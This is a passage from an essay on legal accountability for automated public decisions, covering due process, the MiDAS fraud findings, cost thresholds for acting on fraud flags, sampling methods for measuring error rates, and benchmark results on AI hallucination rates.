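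SAS's trade secrets did not excuse the district. Smith wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel of staff and managers to advise on teacher appraisal, and pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to AFT, the union's national body.

### Technological due process

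Houston's teachers could bring a representative, hear the evidence and cross-examine witnesses, but these rights don't help a teacher challenge a score that nobody can check. Danielle Citron had already explained in *Technological Due Process* (2008) why older legal protections fail when software makes decisions. American law gives a person notice and a hearing when an agency decides her case, and generally requires public consultation when an agency makes a rule for everyone. Software does both at once. Programmers change a rule when they translate it into code, usually without meaning to, and the software then applies the altered rule to thousands of cases without any public consultation.

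Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 rules that had never been through public consultation, and some of them contradicted the law. Calo and Citron report that the system ended Medicaid for breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits that no statute authorised.

Hearings correct fewer of these mistakes than one might expect, because hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right and poor notices discourage people from asking for a hearing. Citron also argues that the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* works badly here. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to work out why a system went wrong, and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. A judge who looks only at her case will refuse the expense, even if the same fault affects 2,000 people and $6 million is at stake.

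Citron proposes "technological due process" to replace protections that automation has weakened. It would include notices that give real reasons, records of the facts and rules behind each decision, safeguards at hearings, and public scrutiny of the rules in the code. Agencies would also investigate the quality of their own systems instead of waiting for claimants to expose faults. That would protect people who never appeal, but an outside forum would still need to check that agencies look for their own mistakes.

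Later work has focused on record-keeping. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an official's authority if the agency never recorded it, although a good record does not create a right to contest anything. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that organisations should keep records at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects. They argue that explaining the model alone misses problems that begin elsewhere, such as managers using a tool for an unsuitable purpose.

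### Proving that the software applied the announced rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains why publishing source code often does less than hoped to open a system to scrutiny. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. In machine learning, the rule the system applies comes from the data, so the code shows only how the system learns. Publishing the rules for selecting tax audits would also help tax cheats. And a person who reads a published rule still cannot tell whether the authority used it in her case.

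They propose that authorities prove something narrower, which they call procedural regularity. It has four parts:

1. The authority used the same rule for every decision.
2. It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
3. The rule and the person's data are enough to reproduce each decision.
4. Nobody with an interest in the outcome controlled any random choices.

The second part stops officials from designing a rule to target a particular person, for instance by adding weight to that person's combination of postcode, sex and birth month.

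An authority can use cryptography to prove that it applied a fixed rule correctly while keeping the rule secret. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that does not reveal the rule but prevents the authority from later substituting a different one. After a decision, it can produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule gives this result for this person's data without disclosing the rule. In Houston, such a proof might have shown a teacher that SAS's formula produced her score, without revealing the formula. It would not have shown that the test results entered into the formula were correct.

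The method is most useful where people suspect favouritism. Kroll and colleagues apply it to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which selects would-be immigrants at random. Without safeguards, a corrupt official could rerun a computerised draw until it selected the people they wanted.

Such a proof offers much less protection against bad rules, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. Dana's authority could prove all four points about its flawed averaging rule. If the sealed rule is the program itself, bugs included, a proof would also confirm that Horizon had correctly followed its own code when it recorded one delivery of cash as four.

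### Deciding people's treatment by prediction

When software learns from past cases to predict what a person will do, nobody writes the rule directly. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then decide how to treat them on that basis. Their criticism covers bail scores and child-protection scores but not software that applies existing benefit rules, so it does not extend to Horizon or Dana's case.

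Developers persuade the public to accept these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues argue that a system that doesn't meet these promises has exceeded the power the public entrusted to its operators. They identify seven flaws that arise from the method itself, and conclude that people should presume such a system illegitimate until its developer or user shows how it avoids them. Their argument is more about performance than respect, so a supporter of the comparative view could accept much of it.

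Two of the flaws explain why even an accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision:

- **Predicting an outcome does not tell officials what to do about it.** A student may be likely to leave college because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring will not change that. The decision can also alter the outcome, since a higher bail amount may make someone more likely to reoffend. According to *prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, predictions of unemployment can fulfil themselves. If an office gives less help to people it expects to stay unemployed, more of them will, and its predictions will look accurate.
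- **The software may predict the wrong thing.** A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the data record arrests, which also depend on where police patrol. A perfect forecast of arrests would carry that distortion into the court's decisions.

The other five flaws are training data that do not match the place where the system is used, the difficulty of predicting people's lives, unequal error rates between groups, people changing their behaviour to suit the score, and the cost of real appeals. One bail tool was trained on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is more than ten times rarer than in the training data, so courts detain too many people. To offer real appeals, an authority would have to explain the data and the model to each person and pay staff to review disputes, which would use up some of the savings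 that made the system attractive.

Wang and colleagues checked eight prominent systems and found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each. The evidence is uneven, and for a life-insurance tool it is partial or circumstantial for every flaw. Private companies developed seven of the eight systems, some for private decisions such as hiring and lending. The child-protection and bail examples are the most relevant to public authorities and among the best documented.

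Jon Kleinberg and colleagues defended prediction with the example of an umbrella. Someone deciding whether to carry one needs only a forecast, because carrying it does not affect the rain. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) describes later research on using predictions to allocate public resources. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem as simple as the umbrella. But *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models the allocation of limited help to people at risk, where an accurate ranking of their risk is enough. This is plausible for emergency cash, which helps nearly anyone who is short of money, but less plausible for a training course that suits some jobseekers and wastes other people's time.

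The child-protection trial in Colorado is a better reply. It measured what happened to children after the decisions, as the critics say developers should, and found fewer hospital admissions for injuries when workers could see the risk scores. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) also favours judging these systems by their effects, not just their predictions. But the Colorado result does not help a parent who wants to dispute a score.

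Johnson and Zhang argue that the usual alternative, eligibility categories written by officials, is worse because the categories are crude and seldom tested, and because officials give way to interest groups. Wang and colleagues accept some of this but reply that officials could test their categories and use simple formulas. Individual predictions may not be needed. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals by prediction beats giving aid to whole groups only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high.

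Wang and colleagues also suggest a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. An authority that uses a lottery cannot give anyone a personal reason for losing, so if respect always requires one, lotteries fail that requirement too. The authority can still justify the lottery itself by saying that there were too few places and no reliable way to rank the applicants. It could defend a predictive score in the same way if it had good evidence that the score helped.

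Wang and colleagues ask less of low-stakes uses and accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative does serious harm. In their 2023 draft, they wrote that the concerns make such systems "presumptively illegitimate", while their thesis in the 2024 journal version is that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

### Explanations that are empty or costly

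An explanation does little for someone who has lost her income if nobody will act on it. If Agency B corrected none of its mistakes, it would send 1,000 people reasons for wrong decisions. The Post Office could accurately explain every shortfall as the difference between Horizon's figure and the cash in the branch, but this did not help. Software that drafts rulings may make this worse. Nevada's appeals tool writes the reasons as well as the result, so clear reasons are no longer evidence that anybody thought about the case.

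This is a good objection to rules that require only an explanation. Bovens's definition also requires that the forum be able to question the actor and impose consequences. In the two-agency example, the size of *r* is the practical test of whether an agency's reasons help.

A system that people can understand may make more mistakes than one they cannot, though sometimes the difference is small. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a simple model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that had access to 137. The credit-scoring company FICO also found that complex models did only slightly better, and it kept simpler ones. For recognising faces, however, no formula that a person could work out by hand is likely to come close to the accuracy of a complex model.

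The earlier arithmetic shows how much accuracy is worth giving up. Suppose a complex system makes 100 mistakes that nobody can challenge, and a simple one makes 150. The simple system leaves fewer mistakes uncorrected if people can use its reasons to correct more than a third of its mistakes. If the simple system makes 400 mistakes, people would have to correct more than three quarters of them, and the authority would probably do better to keep the complex system and answer for it in another way.

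The agency could justify its choice of system to an auditor and have an official decide disputed cases again from the evidence. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that people should have to understand the models used to judge them, and think people care more about a system's purpose and its effects on them. Dana does not need to know how the software works if an official will look at her payslips and give reasons for a new decision. A defendant with a high risk score is in a harder position because no document shows what he will do next year, so the official who reviews his case can only make another prediction.

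## How the cost of wrong decisions should set the amount of proof required

Whichever side has to prove that a system is reliable, the amount of proof needed depends on how often the system is wrong about the people it accuses and how much a wrong accusation harms them. The accuracy figures that authorities and vendors often quote are a poor guide to either.

### Why an accurate system can make mostly false accusations

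Suppose an authority runs fraud-detection software on 100,000 claims, of which 2 percent are fraudulent. The software flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The software correctly classifies 1,800 fraudulent claims and 93,100 honest ones, so its accuracy is 94.9 percent. But 4,900 of its 6,700 flags, or 73 percent, are wrong. There are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so the 5 percent of honest claims it wrongly flags outnumber the 90 percent of fraudulent claims it catches. Software that flagged nobody would be more accurate, at 98 percent, but would catch no fraud.

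The share of wrong flags also depends on how common fraud is among the claims the software checks. If 20 percent of the claims were fraudulent, the same software would flag 18,000 fraudulent claims and 4,000 honest ones, and only 18 percent of its flags would be wrong. A vendor that tested it on files investigators already suspected could truthfully report that most flags were right, while an authority that then ran it on every claim would find that most were wrong.

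The flag is still useful, because a flagged claim has a 27 percent chance of being fraudulent, compared with 2 percent for a claim picked at random. The important question is what an authority may do to someone based on a 27 percent chance.

### The threshold for acting on a flag

If an authority acts on a flagged claim, it may accuse an honest person, and if it does nothing, it may miss a fraud. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is fraudulent, *C* the cost of a wrong accusation and *M* the cost of a missed fraud.

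1. Acting is a mistake only if the claim is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*.
2. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the claim is fraudulent, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*.
3. Acting is therefore better when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *M*.
4. Rearranging gives the rule: act only if *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *M*).

Suppose a missed fraud costs the authority $2,000 and a wrong accusation costs it $100 in staff time. If the authority counts only its own costs, it will act whenever the probability of fraud is above 100/2,100, or 4.8 percent. If it also counts an $8,000 loss to the person wrongly accused, in stopped payments, penalties and legal fees, a wrong accusation costs $8,100 and the threshold rises to 8,100/10,100, or about 80 percent. A flagged case with a 27 percent probability of fraud passes the first threshold but falls far short of the second.

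If the authority accuses all 6,700 people, it stops $3.6 million of fraud and spends $490,000 on wrong accusations, so it records a gain of about $3.1 million. Its accounts do not include the $39.2 million that the 4,900 honest claimants lose.

These costs are invented, and someone could fairly object that $2,000 is too low for a missed fraud because unpunished fraud encourages more of it. But once we count the claimant's loss, a missed fraud would have to cost more than $22,000 to justify accusing people on a flag alone.

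Judges reasoned in a similar way about standards of proof long before authorities used such software. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required proof beyond reasonable doubt before a court could find a 12-year-old boy delinquent for stealing $112. Justice Harlan wrote in his concurrence that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two possible mistakes. In a private dispute over money, wrongly finding for either side is about equally bad, so *C* equals *M* and the threshold is 50 percent, the ordinary civil standard. Convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, so the criminal standard is much higher. Courts do not attach a percentage to "clear and convincing evidence", but a court that read it as 80 percent would be treating a wrong finding as four times as bad as a missed one.

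The threshold also depends on what the authority proposes to do. With a missed fraud still costing $2,000, and assuming that each step would stop the fraud, it might look like this:

| Step the authority takes | Cost if the claimant is honest | Probability of fraud needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for payslips and keeps paying | $100 | 4.8 percent |
| Stops payments for a few weeks | $1,100 | 35 percent |
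| Accuses the claimant of fraud and adds a penalty | $8,100 | 80 percent |

A flag by itself justifies only the first step. To accuse someone, the authority needs evidence about that person. Suppose it obtains weekly payroll records for everyone flagged, and these contradict 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and, because of clerical errors, 2 percent of the honest ones. The records would then contradict 1,620 fraudulent claims and 98 honest ones, so 94 percent of accusations based on them would be right. Software can therefore be a good way of choosing whose records to check even when it is much too weak to support an accusation.

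### What *Mathews v. Eldridge* weighs

The balancing test for due process works on similar lines. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a state agency had concluded from medical reports that a man receiving disability benefits was no longer disabled. It told him why and considered his written reply, and the government then stopped his payments. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. The Court weighed the three factors as follows:

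1. The private interest at stake was having an income while he waited, since he would receive full back pay if he won. The wait for a decision after a hearing was more than a year. But the Court thought disabled workers were likely to be less needy than the welfare recipients who had won a right to a prior hearing in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), because disability benefits do not depend on poverty.
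2. The Court thought a hearing would add little protection against error, because doctors' written reports settle most such cases.
3. The government's interest included the cost of the hearings and of paying ineligible people until they lost. The Court added that this money might in the end come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

Eldridge lost his case. The three factors are close to the terms of the threshold rule. The private interest is most of *C*, the risk of error is the chance of incurring it, and the government's interest includes *M* and the price of the safeguard. Suppose the payroll checks in the fraud example cost $50 a flag, or $335,000 in total. They would also let 180 frauds through, costing $360,000, and would spare 4,802 honest people a loss of $8,000 each, or about $38 million. A court applying *Mathews* to those figures should require the checks even if it thought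 the honest people's losses were a tenth as large.

The U.S. Supreme Court later used the same factors to choose a standard of proof in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982). New York allowed its courts to end parents' rights to their children permanently if neglect was more likely than not. A majority of five reasoned that wrongly refusing to end those rights leaves a child in an uneasy situation, while wrongly ending them destroys a family for good, so it required at least clear and convincing evidence. The dissenters would have judged New York's procedures as a package, but the majority replied that lawyers and appeals cannot make up for too low a standard. The majority also said that a standard has to be set in advance for a whole class of cases. A cut-off score in fraud software is also set in advance for a whole class of cases, but a programmer or manager may have chosen it.

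*Mathews* has no scale for comparing its factors, one of several omissions that matter when software makes the decision. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticised the Court for concentrating on technique rather than value. Justice Brennan's dissent illustrates the problem. He noted that after the payments stopped, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay would not have returned the house, but the majority described the interest as a temporary loss of income.

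The Court also said that procedural rules should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That is reasonable if mistakes are random, but a court that considers only typical cases will approve an averaging rule like the one used against Dana.

The test also leaves out who created the risk and whether the person exposed to it could have avoided it. It requires judges to give substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgment that their procedures are fair. That made more sense in Eldridge's case, where the agency told him its reasons and let him see its file before it stopped paying, than it does where nobody has estimated how often the software is wrong. *Mathews* allows for a different result, since the Court said that due process is flexible. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that automated eligibility decisions are among the changes that may require courts to reweigh the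 factors.

### Which MiDAS cases the 93 percent covers

Michigan's unemployment agency found people guilty of fraud when the chance that they had committed it was far below 80 percent. The usual evidence is a 93 percent error rate, which many writers apply to too many people.

The 93 percent figure comes from a review that the state released in December 2016. It covered 22,427 cases, all decided by the computer between October 2013 and August 2015, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The software had flagged 53,633 cases in that period, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), so the state reviewed fewer than half of them. Gilman nevertheless applies the 93 percent to more than 40,000 accused people, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives it as the system's error rate for the whole period.

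The state kept reviewing cases, including those in which staff had taken part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published an interim count in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the final count that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

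| Date of review | Cases covered | Number | Share of fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Decided by the computer alone | 22,427 | 93 percent |
| May 2017 | Staff had some involvement | 14,454 | 47.5 percent |
| August 2017 | Decided by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| August 2017 | Started by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

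The August figures are the best for the system as a whole. Together they show that the state reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 fraud findings, or 70 percent. Applying 93 percent to all of them would overstate the number of wrong findings by about 14,000. Neither figure includes the 4,955 cases that people had already taken through the appeals process.

Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed in the final review had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. In other cases, the employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks she claimed benefits.

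That second mistake appears to have been common. In the interim count, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter in 72 percent of the reversals up to May 2017, as Dana's authority averaged hers over a year. It reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often difficult to get. Some reversals therefore show only that the agency could not prove fraud, not that there was none. The state had the burden of proving fraud, so whether it could do so is the right test of whether it should have made the accusation. However, it does not follow that 70 or 93 percent of the accused were innocent of everything alleged.

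### How little evidence the accusations rested on

MiDAS never estimated the probability of fraud. The judge in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five of the accused in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, described how it worked. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, it found that she had deliberately deceived the agency. It made the same finding if she ticked certain boxes, even if she also said she had not meant to give false information.

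Failing to reply is evidence of fraud only if dishonest people are less likely to reply than honest ones. If 70 percent of both groups miss the questionnaire, a missing reply does not change the probability of fraud. Many people had an innocent reason to miss it. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013, and the agency posted the questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. According to Government Technology, the agency also ran the software on claims dating back to 2007, so some people would have had to account for wages from years earlier.

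A year after the questionnaire, Cahoo received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She said she had not known about either document, though the judge thought her testimony suggested she had some notice. She filed for bankruptcy in 2016. The agency tried to stop the court from cancelling the debt, arguing that it arose from fraud, and about a month later the agency issued a new decision in her case.

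The size of the penalty gives an estimate of what the threshold should have been. The law set the penalty at two to four times the overpayment, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500. Someone who had made an honest mistake owed the overpayment anyway, so a wrong finding of fraud cost her at least the penalty. If missing a real fraud costs the state the overpayment, a penalty of four times that amount gives a threshold of 4/5, or 80 percent, and a penalty of twice the amount gives 67 percent. The state's final review upheld only 15 percent of the findings that the computer made alone and 56 percent of those that went to an investigator, both below the lower threshold.

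If the state counts a fraudulent payment as a loss, it has to count a penalty as one too. An economist might object that a penalty only moves money from one person to another and destroys nothing, but the same is true of a fraudulent payment.

The penalties were income for the state's budget. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and Michigan Public reported that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. If an authority keeps what it wrongly collects, its *C* can be negative, in which case its threshold falls below zero and, by its own accounting, it gains from accusing everyone.

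Before MiDAS, some of the agency's staff seem to have considered the claimant's loss when deciding whether to find fraud. The consulting firm CSG advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it "too punitive on the claimant". CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. The agency automated the findings but let the computer decide some cases without an examiner.

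Gilman reports that some of the accused lost homes and jobs because of damaged credit scores, and that marriages broke up. One man hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and a judge found no evidence of fraud, according to Michigan Public (2015). Losses varied widely. In the interim review, the agency owed refunds in only 13 percent of the reversed cases, often because it had not yet collected the penalty. The accused who did lose money waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

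### Size, choice and exit

These losses seem wrong because they were large, because they fell on people who had not chosen the software, and because the accused had not agreed to the risk and could not avoid it. These reasons support different duties.

The more harm a wrong decision would do, the more proof should be required. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing people to mental hospitals, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an individual should not share the risk of error equally with society when she could suffer much more harm than the state. It noted that some courts require stronger proof in civil fraud cases because a false finding damages a person's reputation. By the same reasoning, an authority can recover a simple overpayment on the ordinary civil standard but needs stronger proof to find that someone committed fraud. A loss should also count for more when it falls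 on someone who is short of money, because losing $300 may lead to a claimant's eviction even if it would only annoy an official.

The size of the loss from a wrong decision matters equally, whoever bears it. An authority that had to pay every wrongly accused person $8,000, promptly and in full, would set its threshold at 80 percent without being required to. When the loss falls on someone else, the authority has a reason to act at a threshold of 4.8 percent and to avoid finding out how often it is wrong. That supports giving the authority the burden of proof and letting someone else check its evidence.

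Totals can also hide unfairness. Suppose a wrong accusation cost the claimant only $600 and the authority $100. Accusing all 6,700 flagged people, 4,900 of them honest, would then cost $3.43 million and stop $3.6 million of fraud. The threshold rule would allow this because the net gain is $170,000. Shared among a million taxpayers, that is 17 cents each, while each honest person accused loses $600. Someone might choose to risk $600 of her own money at similar odds, but it is much harder to justify imposing that risk on others for such a small benefit to each of those who gain. This is a reason to treat the threshold as a minimum. How far above it an authority should go is a moral judgment.

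Bank customers consent to the risk of wrongful suspicion in a way that benefit claimants do not. They accept it when they open an account, and they can move their money if they dislike how the bank behaves. If they stay, that is some evidence that the risk is tolerable, and if they leave, that puts pressure on the bank. A person who has lost her job has no second unemployment agency to turn to, and she can hardly decline to claim if she needs the money for rent. A critic quoted in Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) objected that citizens should not be "guinea pigs" for testing whether such systems work.

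But a lack of consent cannot be enough to forbid a risk. Caseworkers also accuse honest people, and nobody individually consents to being checked by a caseworker, so an authority that needed each person's consent could not check claims at all. It also cannot always let people opt out of automated checks, because those who were cheating would choose whichever route caught fewer of them.

The authority can at least ask whether honest claimants would have reason to accept the bargain. In the original example, each honest claimant runs a 5 percent risk of losing $8,000, an average loss of $400. If the authority divided the $3.6 million it saved by stopping fraud among honest claimants, each would receive about $37. No informed claimant would agree to that. With the payroll checks, the average loss falls to about $8, and each claimant's share of the $3.24 million saved, less the $335,000 cost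 of checking, is about $30. An honest claimant could reasonably accept that bargain, and an authority that cannot ask for consent should be able to show that its system offers a similar one.

### Taxpayers and voters

Defenders of strict fraud controls reply that taxpayers did not choose to lose money to fraud either. This is true, and it is why the rule includes *M*. An authority that counted only the claimant's loss would act only when it was certain. Fraud can also hurt other claimants if it uses up a limited budget, as the Court said in *Mathews*.

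However, if neither side consented, the comparison depends on the size of each loss and how widely it is spread. If the authority in the example ignored fraud altogether, it would lose $4 million, or $4 for each of a million taxpayers, whereas each wrongly accused claimant loses $8,000. Fraud on the scale of the pandemic thefts would raise *M* and so lower the threshold, but an authority should still make any check that protects the claimant and costs far less than the fraud it stops.

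The other reply is that voters choose governments, so the public has accepted the risks that governments take. Michigan fits this argument fairly well. According to Undark, its elected governor signed a bill in 2011 that funded fraud-detection software. The 400 percent penalty was set by a statute that the agency could not change. Justice Black made a constitutional version of the argument in his *Winship* dissent, where he wrote that due process means following the law of the land and that judges should not replace it with their own ideas of fairness. Harlan answered by citing an 1856 opinion in which the Court said that due process restrains the legislature as well as the executive, so Congress cannot make a procedure lawful merely by enacting it.

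Elections also offer the accused weak protection, even when everybody knows the facts, because most voters do not claim unemployment benefits in a given year and they share the savings from accusations that fall on a small minority. A legislature is entitled to decide how seriously the state should treat fraud, and so to influence *M* and the penalty. But the probability that a flag is right, whether 27 or 90 percent, is a question of fact, and voters cannot hold anyone responsible for it until somebody measures and publishes it. The 93 percent figure came out in December 2016, sixteen months after the agency had stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. That month, Michigan's legislature approved a bill writing the agency's reforms into law, and the state now prohibits findings of fraud based solely on a computer-identified mismatch.

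## What evidence would show that a system is reliable

An authority can measure how often its software is wrong without publishing the code or understanding every part of the model. The authority needs a fair sample of decisions and a trustworthy way to find the right answer in each one.

### From a decision to a sample

The authority should first state the decision it wants to defend, such as "We stop a household's payments when its score is above 80." This specifies an action, a group of people and a cut-off, so someone can count how often the action was right. "The software detects fraud" is too vague to test. Changing the action, the group or the cut-off calls for a new test. For example, stopping payments needs stronger evidence than asking for payslips.

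An authority should choose the error that matters before it sees any results, because if it calculates a dozen measures afterwards, it will usually find one that makes its system look good. If the decision is an accusation, that error is accusing an honest person, and the authority should report the false discovery rate, which is the share of accusations that are wrong. If the software decides who gets a benefit, the error that matters is refusing someone who qualifies.

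The sample used to test a system has to be drawn at random from everyone the system handled, including people it did not flag. A sample of flagged claims shows how many flags were wrong, but it can't show how many frauds the system missed or whether it missed them more often in one group than another. Some affected people may never have received a decision. By 2008 the IRS had cut the error rate on its telephone help line to 9 percent, according to Ho and colleagues, but that figure covered only callers who got through. The agency had also set a target under which nearly three in ten callers seeking an assistor would not reach one.

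People who have not seen the software's answer should then decide the sampled cases again from the original evidence. This would catch the error in Dana's case. In a random sample of 300 claimants, about 15 would have irregular earnings like hers. Reviewers with payslips would find the errors in those 15 cases, but reviewers who only checked that the software had averaged each person's pay correctly would find none, and the authority could report a perfect score. It also helps to have two reviewers decide some of the cases separately. If they disagree about 8 cases in 100, a claim that the software is wrong in 2 percent of cases doesn't mean much.

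Testers can check a service that answers questions by asking it questions they already know the answers to. Congress's auditors first did this with the IRS help line in 1978 and found 87 percent of the answers correct. In 1987 they found 38 percent wrong or incomplete. They had improved their questions and sampling by then, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was real. The IRS thought the auditors' methods were unfair and built its own test-call survey in 1988, which the auditors checked and accepted the following year. Later accuracy figures are more believable because the agency and its critics had agreed on how to measure its mistakes.

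### How many cases are enough

Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that fits the result:

1. If the system is wrong in a share *p* of all cases, the chance that one sampled case is right is 1 − *p*.
2. The chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
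3. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would make the result less than 5 percent likely, which is what "95 percent confidence" means here.
4. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

With 300 clean cases, 3/*n* is 1 percent. A system that was wrong 1 percent of the time would produce 300 correct decisions in a row only about 4.9 percent of the time, so the authority can say that its error rate is below about 1 percent. With 30 clean cases it can say only that the rate is below about 10 percent. Each error that the reviewers find raises the limit:

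| Errors found in 300 cases | Error rate the authority can claim to be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 percent |
| 1 | 1.6 percent |
| 2 | 2.1 percent |
| 5 | 3.5 percent |

A random sample of 300 decisions estimates the error rate about as precisely for a state with 10 million claims as for a city with 10,000. If each review takes two hours, reviewing the sample takes 600 hours of staff time.

Showing that a system is very unreliable takes a much smaller sample than showing that it is reliable. California's unemployment agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a tool from the vendor Pondera had marked as possibly fraudulent, and about 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate. If the agency had investigated 20 randomly chosen flagged claims before stopping any payments, it could have expected to find that about 11 were legitimate.

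The rule is harder to satisfy for small groups within a sample. If a sample of 300 includes 15 people with irregular earnings, correct decisions for all 15 would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 18 percent for that group. To show that the group's rate is below 1 percent, the authority needs 300 cases from the group itself, all decided correctly. A random sample would have to include about 6,000 people to produce that many, so it is easier to draw 300 directly from the group and report its result separately.

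Measuring rare errors also requires large samples. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, the software flagged 6,700 and missed 200 frauds among the other 93,300. A sample of 300 unflagged claims would probably contain one fraud or none. If it contained none, the authority could say that fewer than 1 percent of unflagged claims were fraudulent, but that could still mean up to 933 missed frauds. Since the software caught 1,800 frauds, the authority could claim only that the software catches at least about two thirds of frauds, although the true figure is 90 percent.

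All of this assumes that the system stays the same, and it rarely does. Vendors update software, legislatures change the rules, and a recession brings in claimants with different work histories. Checking 25 random cases every month would give the authority 300 a year and a quick warning of serious faults. If an update made 10 percent of decisions wrong, there would be a 93 percent chance of finding at least one error in the next month's 25 cases. If it made 1 percent wrong, the chance in a given month would be only about 22 percent.

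### Appeals, vendors' figures and general benchmarks

Authorities often offer evidence that is easier to collect, most commonly the number of successful appeals. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 200 people appeal and 100 win. The agency might report that 1 percent of its refusals were wrong, which assumes that the 9,800 people who did not appeal were correctly refused. A critic might say that half were wrong, which assumes that the people who appealed were typical. Both assumptions are guesses. The number of successful appeals can also fall because the agency made the appeal form longer. Appeals can show what kinds of mistakes a system makes, so authorities should read them, but they can't give an error rate.

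Vendors' figures usually don't measure what matters most to claimants. Georgia's labor department said that its chatbot "accurately identified requests 99% of the time via chat". That figure measures how often the chatbot recognised what someone was asking about, but when Ho and colleagues asked it which documents a person needs to file for unemployment insurance, it couldn't answer. They also mention a chief executive whom US authorities charged with lying about how well the company's AI fraud detector worked. That case is extreme, but even an honest vendor may have tested its product on claims unlike the buyer's. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells Australian agencies that they are still responsible for managing the risks when they hire an outside provider.

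General benchmarks compare AI models on a fixed set of questions and have the advantage that the models' sellers don't run them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the firm updated in October 2026, tests factual knowledge in fields including law, health and business. It is especially relevant to software that advises the public because it measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining is what the firm calls its hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon 11 percent. In announcements the same autumn, the firm put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent, both at their maximum effort settings.

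A model with a low guessing rate can also give fewer correct answers. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, more than any other model. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 scored 46, so it was wrong on about 22 percent of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and its low guessing rate imply that it was right on about 59 percent, wrong on about 5 percent and gave no full answer to the rest. I would choose Gemini 4 Carbon's pattern for a benefits help line, because a claimant who reads "I don't know, please call this number" can still call, while one who is wrongly told she doesn't qualify may give up.

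But these figures are not error rates for any public service. The test measures what a model can recall, whereas a good benefits chatbot would look up the state's own handbook. The questions are also deliberately hard. When the firm removed questions that models had learned to answer, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. An authority can reasonably use the results to decide which models to try, but it then has to test the one it chooses on its own claimants' questions.

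### Amsterdam's welfare model

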